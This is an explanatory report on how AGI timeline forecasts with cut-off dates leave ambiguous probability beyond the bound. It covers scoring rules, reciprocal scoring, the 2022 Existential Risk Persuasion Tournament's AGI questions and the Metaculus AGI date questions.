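# AGI forecasting questions with a cut-off date, and the probability they leave beyond it

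## What a question with a cut-off date asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Many forecasts of its arrival come from questions with a cut-off date, in which people give the probability that AGI will exist by a certain year. If a forecaster gives a 75% probability of AGI by 2100, the remaining 25% covers every later date, whether 2110 or 2500, as well as the possibility that AGI is never built. Her answer doesn't show how she would divide the 25% among these outcomes.

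Two organisations have collected well-known forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute develops forecasting tools and convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on long-term problems such as AI progress and nuclear risk, according to *About FRI*. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, runs an online platform that combines forecasts from thousands of people into one community prediction.

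The 75% is close to an actual forecast. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month exercise with 169 forecasters. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions in earlier tournaments. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) gives their median probability of AGI by 2100 as 74.8%, meaning that half of the superforecasters who answered gave that probability or a higher one.

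Forecasters need a test for whether AGI exists, and each question sets its own. In the 2022 tournament, the test was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. For a question the institute put to its expert panel in 2026, more than half of the panelists must agree that a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. "Arrival" therefore means the moment when a question's test is met, which could be some time after such a system first exists.

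### The remaining probability

A little notation makes the ambiguity exact. Let T be the arrival time, the year in which AGI arrives. If AGI never arrives, T is infinite. Let F(t) be the cumulative probability of arrival by year t:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

For the forecaster above, F(2100) = 75%. F(t) never falls as t increases, because if AGI arrives by 2050, it has also arrived by 2100. The probability that AGI arrives between two dates is the difference between their values of F. If F(2050) is 40%, the forecaster's probability that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2100 is 75% − 40% = 35%.

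For most waiting times, the cumulative probability eventually rises to 100%. Every light bulb burns out at some point, for example, so only the timing is uncertain. For AGI, the cumulative probability may level off below 100%, at 90% or 60%, and the remainder is the probability that AGI never arrives.

Now let H be the cut-off date, the last date a question asks about. Exactly one of three things happens. AGI arrives by H, or it arrives after H, or it never arrives. The three probabilities add up to 1, and moving the first of them to the other side gives

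1 − F(H) = P(H < T < ∞) + P(T = ∞)

The probability remaining after the cut-off date is the probability that AGI arrives later plus the probability that it never arrives. A question with a cut-off date measures only this total, not how it divides between the two.

Forecasters who give the same answer can assign very different values to the two terms. One may split her remaining 25% into 24% for late arrival and 1% for never, because she thinks AGI is hard but certain to come if research goes on long enough. Another may put 1% on late arrival and 24% on never, because he thinks that if a century of effort fails, the obstacle is probably permanent. Both report 75%, so they will receive the same score in 2100 whether or not AGI has arrived.

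Moving the cut-off H later helps a little to separate late arrival from never, because the probability of arrival after H falls while the probability of never stays the same. If a forecaster leaves 25% after 2100 and 18% after 2199, at least 7 of her 25 points belong to late arrival, and she gives never at most 18%. We can't tell from these figures how she divides the 18% between arrival after 2199 and never.

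### One forecaster, three formats

Question writers have used three main formats for AGI, and it is easiest to see how they relate if one person answers all of them. Call her Clara. She is invented, and so are her beliefs:

| Year t | 2030 | 2038 | 2048 | 2050 | 2058 | 2100 | 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's F(t) | 10% | 25% | 37.5% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 82% |

In the simplest format, forecasters give the probability of AGI by each of several fixed dates. The 2022 tournament used 2030, 2050 and 2100. Asked about the same years, Clara answers 10%, 40% and 75%. Her answers give only three points on her probability curve, so a reader can tell that it crosses 50% between 2050 and 2100, but not in which year.

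A date distribution asks for the whole curve, on a scale that ends at some upper bound. Readers usually see such a curve through its percentiles. The 25th percentile is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 25% likely, which for Clara is 2038. Her 50th percentile, also called her median, is 2058, and her 75th is 2100. (This is a second use of the word median. The tournament's 74.8% is the middle of many people's answers, whereas Clara's 2058 is the middle of one person's uncertainty. A phrase such as "the median expert's median year" contains both.)

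Suppose that Clara's scale ends in 2199 and she still has 18% of her probability to place. She can place it after that date only if the question has an open upper bound, which allows probability beyond the end of the scale. With a closed bound, she would have to assign the 18% to years before 2200 and so claim a certainty she lacks. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for open bounds if there is even a small chance of a value outside the range. The platform's own AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has an open upper bound. In August 2025, the community's median was July 2032, and 1.4% of its probability lay beyond 2199.

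The last format splits the question in two. Clara first gives the probability that AGI arrives before 2100, which is 75% ("by" and "before" differ by at most a year, which does not matter here). Then she gives the year in which she expects AGI if it does arrive before 2100. To find that year, she sets aside the 25% of her probability that lies beyond the cut-off and finds the middle of the remaining 75%. Half of 75% is 37.5%, which her curve reaches in 2048.

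So Clara can report 2058, her unconditional median, in one format and 2048, her conditional median, in another without having changed her mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its expert panel's answers in the same two-part form. The median answers were an 80% probability of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, arrival in 2050. Quoted alone, 2050 looks like an unconditional prediction of when AGI will arrive, and readers don't see the 20% probability that it won't arrive before 2100.

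Clara's answers in all three formats come from the same probability curve, which ends at the last date on the scale. She put 25% of her probability after 2100 and 18% after 2199, but nobody asked her how much of that probability was for AGI never arriving.

### Scores, and why the questions stop

A question writer could drop the date and ask "Will AGI ever arrive?", but problems arise after someone makes a forecast.

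Forecasting tournaments and platforms try to reward honesty, and for that they use a proper scoring rule: a rule under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what he or she believes. Not every plausible rule has this property. Suppose that the score were just the probability given to the outcome that happened. A forecaster who believes in an event at 80% would then expect 0.68 from an honest report (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.80 from claiming certainty, so exaggeration would pay. Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability instead, which punishes confident mistakes far more heavily than it rewards confident successes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the scores for a forecaster who believes 80% and wonders whether to report 90%. Weighted by her own belief, they come to:

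- Report 80%: 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × (−132) = 28
- Report 90%: 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × (−232) = 21.6

Honest forecasting scores better by about six points. But both lines of the calculation include a term for the event not happening, so the result depends on someone eventually declaring that it did not happen.

That declaration is the question's resolution, the official decision on how it came out under its written criteria. Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes or No, as Ambiguous if the facts are too unclear, or as Annulled if the facts are clear but the question turns out to be faulty. The platform's guidelines ask question writers to consider whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively if the criteria had been met. This check is named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the institute's chief scientist.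 The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one example of a question that does not clearly pass.

A question about whether an event will happen before a cut-off date can resolve as Yes as soon as the event happens, but as No only once that date arrives. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can't resolve as No until 2030. Without the words "before 2030", it could never resolve as No.

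The question "Will AGI ever arrive?" has no clear way to resolve as No, because AGI could still arrive after any number of years without it. Human extinction might settle the question, but nobody would be left to record the result. Metaculus warns authors against such questions because the only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment, which gives forecasters bad incentives. Its scoring formula, which rewarded honesty in the example above, would reward false confidence here. Somebody who believes there is a 60% chance that AGI will eventually arrive would score about 26 points for reporting 60% if it came, and almost 100 for reporting 99.9%, the highest figure the platform accepts. If AGI never came, neither forecast would lose points.

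A cut-off date lets a question resolve No if AGI has not arrived by then. Metaculus' guidelines let the question writer choose the date according to the period of interest, and nothing about AGI makes 2100 a natural boundary.

The repair also treats late arrival and never as a single outcome for forecasters who put probability beyond the bound. For example, Metaculus asked when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, on a scale that ended on March 29, 2022. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as later than the upper bound, which was correct and final. The booster flew in April 2023, but the resolution and the forecasters' scores would have been the same if SpaceX had cancelled the rocket.

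Even with a date, a question about 2100 is hard to score, because most of today's forecasters will not live to see the result. To reward accuracy when answers may be decades away, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect everyone else to work hard and report their best guess at the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. In a randomised experiment, forecasters under this rule were as accurate as those under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both groups did better than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. The experiment could only use questions whose answers became known, so it is indirect evidence about forecasts for the end of the century.

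Reciprocal scoring also weakens the case for having a cut-off. It rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for a question to resolve No, and a tournament could in principle ask directly for the probability that AGI never arrives. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that teams can predict each other's answers even to questions that nobody can ever resolve objectively. But they consider such scores an imperfect substitute for comparing forecasts with real outcomes, so they want tournaments to keep including questions that do resolve.

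The 2022 tournament combined the two approaches. It used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions but still attached dates to its AGI question, so that at least some of the answers could be checked against what happened. Those checks take years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the tournament's 172 questions as resolved, and the next group, which includes the earliest of the three AGI dates, resolves in 2030.

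## The 2022 tournament: AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, mainly to collect probabilities of human extinction, and of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, from causes such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Only two of its 172 questions were directly about when AGI will arrive. Question 51 asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Question 44 asked when a single AI system would pass four specific tests.

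In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger compares the project to surveys that have tracked forecasters' expectations of inflation since the 1960s. He argues that people who debate policy on existential risk already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but rarely state a number. The tournament would give them numbers to start from, even if superforecasters and experts both turned out to be wrong.

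### How the tournament worked

Besides the 80 superforecasters, the tournament had 89 experts, who specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. The median for "all experts" on an AGI question therefore includes forecasts from people who don't specialise in AI. Hadshar reports the AI specialists separately as "domain experts", and this report calls them "AI experts".

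The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast individually, then worked in teams, where they discussed the questions and could revise their answers. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

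Despite the bonuses, neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views during four months of discussion, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described some practical obstacles. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They remembered their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that people could discuss such complex subjects in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

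Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the forecasts below don't reflect it or any later system.

### Question 51: will Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists?

There is no agreed test for AGI, and a list of benchmarks written in 2022 could seem irrelevant by 2050. Naming Bostrom as the judge avoids that problem, because he could consider the AI systems that exist at the time. But the answer depends on one man's standards, and on his being alive and willing to give an opinion.

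If a company built AGI in 2070 and Bostrom agreed that it had, the question would resolve Yes. Hadshar's summary gives the question only as a short phrase, without rules for how it would resolve if he examined the system and was unpersuaded, declined to comment, or had already died. These cases are plausible. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so a rule that accepted only his own words would make the question partly a forecast of his lifespan.

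Most forecasters probably didn't read it that way. The superforecasters' median rises from 20.5% for 2050, when Bostrom would be 77, to 74.8% for 2100. Such a steep rise would be odd if they thought the question could no longer resolve Yes a few decades after 2050. But one team mentioned the difficulty of convincing Bostrom as a possible obstacle, so at least some participants had noticed that AGI could arrive without his affirming it.

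Hadshar gives these medians. The column for the remaining probability is 100% minus the forecast for 2100:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Remaining after 2100 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% | 27–32 |
| All experts | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 12–15 |
| AI experts | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% | 5 |

Subtracting the median forecast for a date from 100% gives the median probability left beyond it. If half of the superforecasters gave at least 74.8%, then half left at most 25.2%. Subtracting one date's median from another's gives only an approximate result, because the person in the middle for 2050 may not be the person in the middle for 2100. By this method, the superforecasters placed about 54 percentage points of probability between 2050 and 2100, and the AI experts placed about 41.

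The two groups differed most on 2050, for which the AI experts' median was more than twice the superforecasters', a gap of 25.5 percentage points. The gap for 2100 was only about 12 points, so much of their disagreement was about which half of the century AGI would arrive in. The superforecasters still left almost twice as much probability after 2100 as the AI experts did.

The remaining probability on this question also includes a case that has little to do with the pace of technology, in which AGI exists in 2100 but the question's test has not been met. If Bostrom affirmed that AGI existed after that date, it would count as a late arrival. If he never did, and the rules allowed no substitute, the question's answer would be "never" even though AGI existed. The medians don't show how much probability forecasters assigned to this case.

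The medians also don't show the range of individual opinion. One team's rationale includes an argument for 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, which leaves no probability after 2100. Another team's includes an argument for close to 0% by 2030, between 15% and 40% by 2050, and about 70% by 2100.

### How much five answers can support

At most 32 of the 80 superforecasters and 15 of the 89 experts answered Question 51 for any one year, and some people answered for only some of the years. Only five AI experts answered, although 23 completed a survey after the tournament. Those five are also part of the "all experts" group, so the similar medians of the two expert groups for 2050 (45.5% and 46%) don't independently confirm each other.

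The median of five answers is the third when they are put in order, so a median of 87% means that at least three of these five people gave AGI by 2100 a probability of 87% or more. Drawing a conclusion about AI experts in general requires some arithmetic.

Suppose that the five were a random sample of all AI experts. Each would have a 50% chance of giving an answer below the median for the whole profession. The chance that all five fall below it is

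(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

and the chance that all five fall above it is the same. The profession's median therefore has a 30 in 32 chance, or about 94%, of lying somewhere between the lowest and the highest of the five answers. To be 94% confident, then, a reader would need the entire range of the five answers, which could be very wide. With 32 superforecasters, the range from the 11th answer to the 22nd gives about 95% confidence and leaves out the ten most extreme answers at each end.

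In practice the uncertainty is greater, because the five were not a random sample. They had volunteered for a four-month tournament, stayed in it and chosen to answer this question.

The same caution applies to changes during the tournament. Hadshar measures disagreement among forecasters by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between individual answers and their average. On Question 51 it fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts. These figures alone don't establish that discussion brought the superforecasters together and drove the AI experts apart.

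But with five experts, one change of mind could produce the second result, a 207% increase in the standard deviation, without any general movement in the group. In an invented example, their forecasts for 2050 start at 40%, 44%, 46%, 48% and 52%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the most confident expert then moves from 52% to 75% and the others stay where they are, the standard deviation rises to about 12.5 points, an increase of 212%, while the median stays at 46%.

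The superforecasters' figure is more reliable because it comes from about 30 people and a similar fall appears on Question 44. It shows that their answers drew closer together, but not whether they became more accurate. That distinction matters because of how the tournament rewarded forecasts.

### Question 44: a date for "advanced AI"

Question 44 replaced the human judge with tests. It asked when developers would have trained and tested a single, publicly known system that could do all of the following:

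- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine
- answer questions competently across diverse fields of expertise
- solve interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

The tournament called such a system "advanced AI". Forecasters did not give probabilities for fixed dates this time. They gave three years: one by which they thought the system 5% likely, one by which they thought it 50% likely and one by which they thought it 95% likely. Hadshar reports the median answer for each:

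| Group | 5% likely by | 50% likely by | 95% likely by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 | 32–34 |
| All experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 | 23–24 |
| AI experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 | 9 |

Question 44 didn't stop at 2100, so a forecaster who expected a long wait could give a date in the next century. At least half of the superforecasters put their 95% date in 2120 or later, which means that they left at least 5% for the period after 2100. The AI experts' median for that date is 2100 itself, so their middle forecaster left 5% after it. Both figures allow for less doubt about this century than Question 51 does, where the same two groups left 25.2% and 13%. (The superforecasters' 5% is only a minimum, and some forecasters treated the late end of the range as a case in which nobody ever builds the system.)

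The middle dates also differ. If the superforecasters' probability on Question 51 rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, it crosses 50% in about 2077, some 17 years after their median for advanced AI. For the AI experts, the same calculation gives 2055, while their median for advanced AI is 2046. The straight line is only a convenience, but both groups clearly expected the four tests to be passed before Bostrom affirmed AGI. Hadshar draws the same conclusion for the superforecasters, who seem to have considered advanced AI a lower bar.

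The tournament's tests were harder than Metaculus's test for "weak" AGI and easier than the one for its main AGI question. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus community medians for those two questions were 2028 and 2040, respectively. The superforecasters' median was therefore 20 years later than the Metaculus median for a harder test.

The teams' rationales help explain the long dates. On one team, a few forecasters expected advanced AI within a decade because of the language models released in the previous year or two. Their teammates countered that people had been working on AI for about 75 years and that many confident predictions had failed in that time.

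Other comments noted that each of the four tests might be achievable on its own, but the question required one system to pass them all. One team thought that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these abilities, so they might first appear together as a by-product of building something more powerful. Its developers might then have little interest in proving that it could play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another team pointed out that the question might never resolve if researchers moved on to a different game. Using specific tests avoids relying on Bostrom's opinion, but makes the resolution depend on what researchers choose to measure.

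### How reciprocal scoring shapes forecasts

Even the 2050 results would come 28 years after the tournament, too late to encourage careful work in 2022, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. In the version Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, each person's prize is inversely proportional to the squared distance between their answer and the median answer of a second group.

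Suppose Clara, the invented forecaster who believes that AGI is 75% likely by 2100, is in the first group and submits 75%. The five members of the second group submit 55%, 65%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so their median is 70%. Clara missed that median by 5 points, a squared error of 25. A colleague who submitted 50% missed it by 20 points, a squared error of 400. Clara's prize is therefore 16 times as large as his, and she can receive it the same day.

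Clara submits what she believes because she expects the second group to aim for accuracy too. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten commentary on the method, calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If each expects the others to say zero, each does best by saying zero too. All three answering zero is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain by changing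 their answer alone.

The lazy equilibrium disappears if Anna always does the serious work and the other two know that someone in the game does. Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching the high-effort answer. This works only if the prize is large enough to make the effort worthwhile and all three believe that anyone who works hard on the question will reach the same answer.

That last belief is hard to hold about AGI. In 2022, superforecasters and experts worked on the same questions for months, and their medians for 2050 still ended 25 percentage points apart. A participant who saw this disagreement had good reason to expect other careful people to reach different answers.

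The effect on Clara's answer can be worked out from a simple model in Karger and colleagues' 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk. A forecaster in the model cares partly about being right and partly about the prize for being close to the others' average. Let w be the weight on being right, between 0 and 1. Her best answer is then

answer = w × (her estimate of the truth) + (1 − w) × (her estimate of the others' average)

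If Clara thinks the others have information as good and as unbiased as hers, she expects them to average 75%, the same as her own estimate, and she answers 75% whatever w is. If she instead considers them too sceptical and expects them to average 55%, and w is 0.25, her best answer is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 55% = 60%, so the prize gives her an incentive to answer 15 points below what she believes.

Karger and colleagues anticipate this problem and try to address it by recruiting people with excellent forecasting records. If the other group has such records, Clara has little reason to expect its members to be biased. Superforecasters have excellent records on short-run questions, but no one had comparable evidence about their forecasts for 2100, so a participant could respect their records and still expect them to be wrong about AGI.

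Forecasters may also be tempted to ignore private information. If Clara finds an important article in a little-known language but doubts that the other group has seen it, she does better to ignore it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a team of a dozen, the size one participant remembered, it is 28%.

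The organisers must also deal with laziness and cheating, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. Karger and colleagues recommend anonymous teams, visible contributions to the discussion and prizes for good rationales. The 2022 tournament followed at least some of this advice, as it gave prizes for written rationales and teammates mostly knew one another by username.

### Agreement and truth

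Even if everyone follows the rules, works hard and reports honestly, two groups could agree on a wrong answer because they have read the same books and share the same assumptions. Reciprocal scoring would reward them as much as if they were right. It could also make a group's answers converge for reasons unrelated to new evidence, so the narrowing among superforecasters isn't by itself evidence for their medians.

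Participants in the tournament predicted other people's forecasts as well as giving their own. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the people who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This may be because good judges of other people's opinions are also good judges of risk, or because people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what is typical. Someone who is right about AI before most others are could score badly for decades under a system that rewards predicting other people's forecasts.

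Karger and colleagues accept the basic objection. They write that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth", because it may reflect shared misconceptions. They think reciprocal scoring should be trusted only if it is shown to reduce noise and bias or to help predict things that people can check.

The 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring tested forecasts only a few weeks ahead. In early June, Karger and colleagues asked participants about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. Those under reciprocal scoring had to predict the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and their single best estimates were as accurate as those of the group under ordinary scoring. But participants also gave a range of percentiles from the 5th to the 95th, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on a measure that used all of these. This is relevant to Question 44, which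 asked for the same kind of range.

The tournament should eventually provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, to see whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the institute's first results. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

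## Platform date questions with an "after the upper bound" answer

The tournament took its last forecasts in October 2022, but forecasters on Metaculus can revise theirs while a question is open. The platform's two main AGI questions opened in 2020 and don't close until around 2200. One asks when developers will first announce a "weakly general" AI system that they have built and tested, and the other asks the same about a "general" one. By October 2026, Metaculus counted about 1,800 forecasters on the first and 1,900 on the second. No tournament question about AGI dates had more than a few dozen.

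### Two tests for AGI

Each question requires one system to pass four tests:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | at least 75% in every subject of a broad question set, and 90% on average |
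| Mathematics or programming | a top-quarter score on the mathematics section of the SAT, read from images of the pages | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS |
| Learning or physical skill | all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

The same system must have all the skills and be able to explain what it is doing, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four separate programs.

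Software alone could meet the weak test, but the general test also depends on progress in robotics. The model car requirement also makes the general question harder than the tournament's "advanced AI" question, which used *Montezuma's Revenge* instead.

Even the general test may be too easy. In April 2026, a very small market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions, put a 76% chance on "yes" for *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The answer depends on whether the market's author feels comfortable using the term AGI for the system that settles the Metaculus question. The author worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still pass.

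### Drawing a forecast

Metaculus' *Question writing* guidelines tell authors to choose a range that covers most of the possible outcomes, not only the most likely ones. The scale for the weak question runs from 27 March 2020 to 4 January 2200 and is open at both ends. In February 2025, the scale for the general question ended on 25 December 2199 and was open at that end. All probability after the upper bound goes into a single answer labelled "> 2200" or "> 2199".

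A forecaster answers with a probability curve instead of a single year. Metaculus explains that the basic shape is a logistic distribution, a symmetrical hump like a bell curve. She can combine up to five of these and give each a weight. If the upper bound is open, she can place probability after it by sliding a hump all the way to the right and adjusting its weight. A table under the graph lists her 25th percentile, median, 75th percentile and the probability after the upper bound.

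Someone who draws just one hump will leave that row almost empty. Suppose that the scale is evenly spaced and a forecaster thinks AGI is 25% likely by 2030 and 75% likely by 2040. Her hump is centred on 2035, and the probability it leaves after year t is

P(T > t) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − 2035)/4.55))

This leaves far less than one chance in a trillion after the end of 2199. Few people are that sure AGI will arrive by then. To leave 18% after 2199, as Clara does, a forecaster has to add a second hump at the right-hand edge and increase its weight until the last row shows that figure. A very low figure in that row can therefore mean either that the forecaster is confident of AGI by 2199 or that she was thinking about the 2030s and didn't draw the tail.

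### What the crowd leaves after the bound

Metaculus keeps each forecaster's latest forecast until they change or withdraw it. The community prediction is based on the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and is meant to be fairly insensitive to outliers. For example, suppose five equally weighted forecasters leave 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 40% after the bound. Their median is 1% and their average is 8.6%. A reader can't tell from either figure that one of the five seriously doubts AGI will arrive by then.

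At the end of August 2025, the crowd left only 2.3% after the upper bound on the weak question, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Earlier that month, it left 1.4% on the general question. Oddly, the easier test has more probability after its bound, even though a world that never achieves weakly general AI is unlikely to produce general AI. The difference may mean little, because different people answer the two questions. Some forecasters may also doubt that anyone will run the weak question's tests, especially a 1980s video game, on systems that could pass them.

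The tails also moved independently of the medians. Between February and August 2025, the general question's median moved more than two years later, from April 2030 to July 2032, but the probability after the bound fell from 1.7% to 1.4%. On the weak question, Metaculus's median moved two weeks earlier between mid-July and the end of August 2025, but the probability after the 2200 bound rose from 1.5% to 2.3%.

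### The medians since August 2025

When Metaculus lists several questions together, it shows each date forecast as a median with the 25th and 75th percentiles, also called the lower and upper quartiles, in brackets. It leaves out the probability after the bound. The two AGI forecasts have changed as follows:

| Month | Weak: 25% by | Weak: median | Weak: 75% by | General: 25% by | General: median | General: 75% by |
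|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2027 | Jun 2030 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 |
| October 2025 | – | Oct 2027 | – | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 |
| June 2026 | Nov 2026 | Jun 2028 | Mar 2032 | Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 |
| October 2026 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 |

In the autumn of 2025, both Metaculus medians moved later, to October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. The median for weakly general AI kept moving later, reaching June 2028 by June 2026. Over the next four months, it moved more than nine months earlier, while the median for general AI moved 27 months earlier.

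The forecasters' expected wait changed even more than the dates suggest, because time was also passing. In August 2025 the median for general AI was almost seven years away, and ten months later it still was. By October 2026 it was about four years away. Earlier swings were much larger. The Decoder reported a median for weakly general AI of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before and from 2050 in early 2020.

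The weak question's lower quartile in October 2026 was 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of the probability on past dates may come from old forecasts that their owners have not updated. But a forecaster can also reasonably put probability there if they suspect that an existing system may already qualify and that the proof will come later. A date question resolves to the date on which its criteria were met, even if Metaculus only decides this later, once the evidence is conclusive.

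The list doesn't give the latest probability the crowd assigned to dates after the upper bound, and the quartiles barely constrain it. An upper quartile of October 2036 for general AI implies only that the crowd assigned less than 25% to dates after 2199.

### What happens if the tail is left out

Suppose a crowd puts 10% after an upper bound at the end of 2199. Somebody who wants a typical arrival date might drop that 10% and take the median of the rest, just as Clara's conditional median leaves out her probability after 2100. The new median is the year in which the crowd's curve reaches 45%, half of the remaining 90%. For an invented crowd:

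| | Whole distribution | After dropping the 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 2030 (curve at 25%) | 2029 (curve at 22.5%) |
| Median | 2040 (curve at 50%) | 2037 (curve at 45%) |
| Upper quartile | 2070 (curve at 75%) | 2058 (curve at 67.5%) |

The median is three years earlier, and the upper quartile is twelve years earlier. The upper quartile shifts the most because the curve is rising slowly by then, so a few percentage points cover many years.

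In general, if u is the probability after the bound, the median without the tail is the year in which the original curve reaches

0.5 × (1 − u)

For the general question in August 2025, u was 1.4%, which gives 49.3%. Dropping a tail this small would move the July 2032 median earlier by only a month or two. Dropping the tail matters much more for someone like Clara, who puts an 18% probability after 2199.

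If enough probability lies after the upper bound, the median and upper quartile can no longer be given as dates. The curve can't rise above 1 − u by the end of the scale. If u is more than 25%, the curve never reaches 75%, and the upper quartile can only be given as "after 2199". If u is more than 50%, the same is true of the median. Dropping the tail would still produce a date in both cases. For example, if a crowd forecast a 60% chance that AGI would arrive after 2199 or never, the median would fall before 2200 because it would be calculated from only the other 40%.

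This can happen even with a late cut-off. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament left a median probability of 25.2% after 2100. If a single forecaster gave that answer on a platform question that ended in 2100, their upper quartile would fall beyond the upper bound.

Averages are less robust than medians because calculating them requires a year for every outcome. Manifold has a copy of Metaculus's general question with the same criteria but a scale that ends in 2100. In April 2026 it displayed an expected value of 2036.38. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, and the other 90% averages 2036. Counting "never" as 2100 gives an average of about 2042, and leaving it out gives 2036. Neither is the expected arrival year, which is undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives.

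### Resolution and scores

The general question resolves to a date if a system passes its tests before the upper bound of 25 December 2199. If none does, it resolves as later than that, like the question about SpaceX's booster.

Metaculus compares each forecast with a "chance" forecast, called the baseline, and adjusts the score so that the baseline itself earns 0. For a question with an open upper bound, the baseline puts 5% after the bound and spreads 95% evenly over the range. If the lower bound is open too, 5% goes there as well and 90% is left for the range. Metaculus gives this formula for an outcome inside the range:

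score = 100 × ln(f / b) / 2

Here f is the forecaster's probability density at the date that occurred, scaled so that spreading 100% of the probability evenly over the range gives a density of 1. The baseline's density, b, is 0.95 if the question has one open bound and 0.9 if it has two.

For an outcome after the bound there is no density to use, since forecasters don't draw a curve there. Metaculus says that it scores this case like a yes-or-no question about whether the outcome is above the bound, using the total probability p that the forecaster placed there. Combined with the 5% baseline, that gives

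score = 100 × ln(p / 0.05) / 2

(Ordinary yes-or-no questions have a baseline of 50%. Using it here would give −332 points to someone who had submitted the chance forecast, which is supposed to score 0.)

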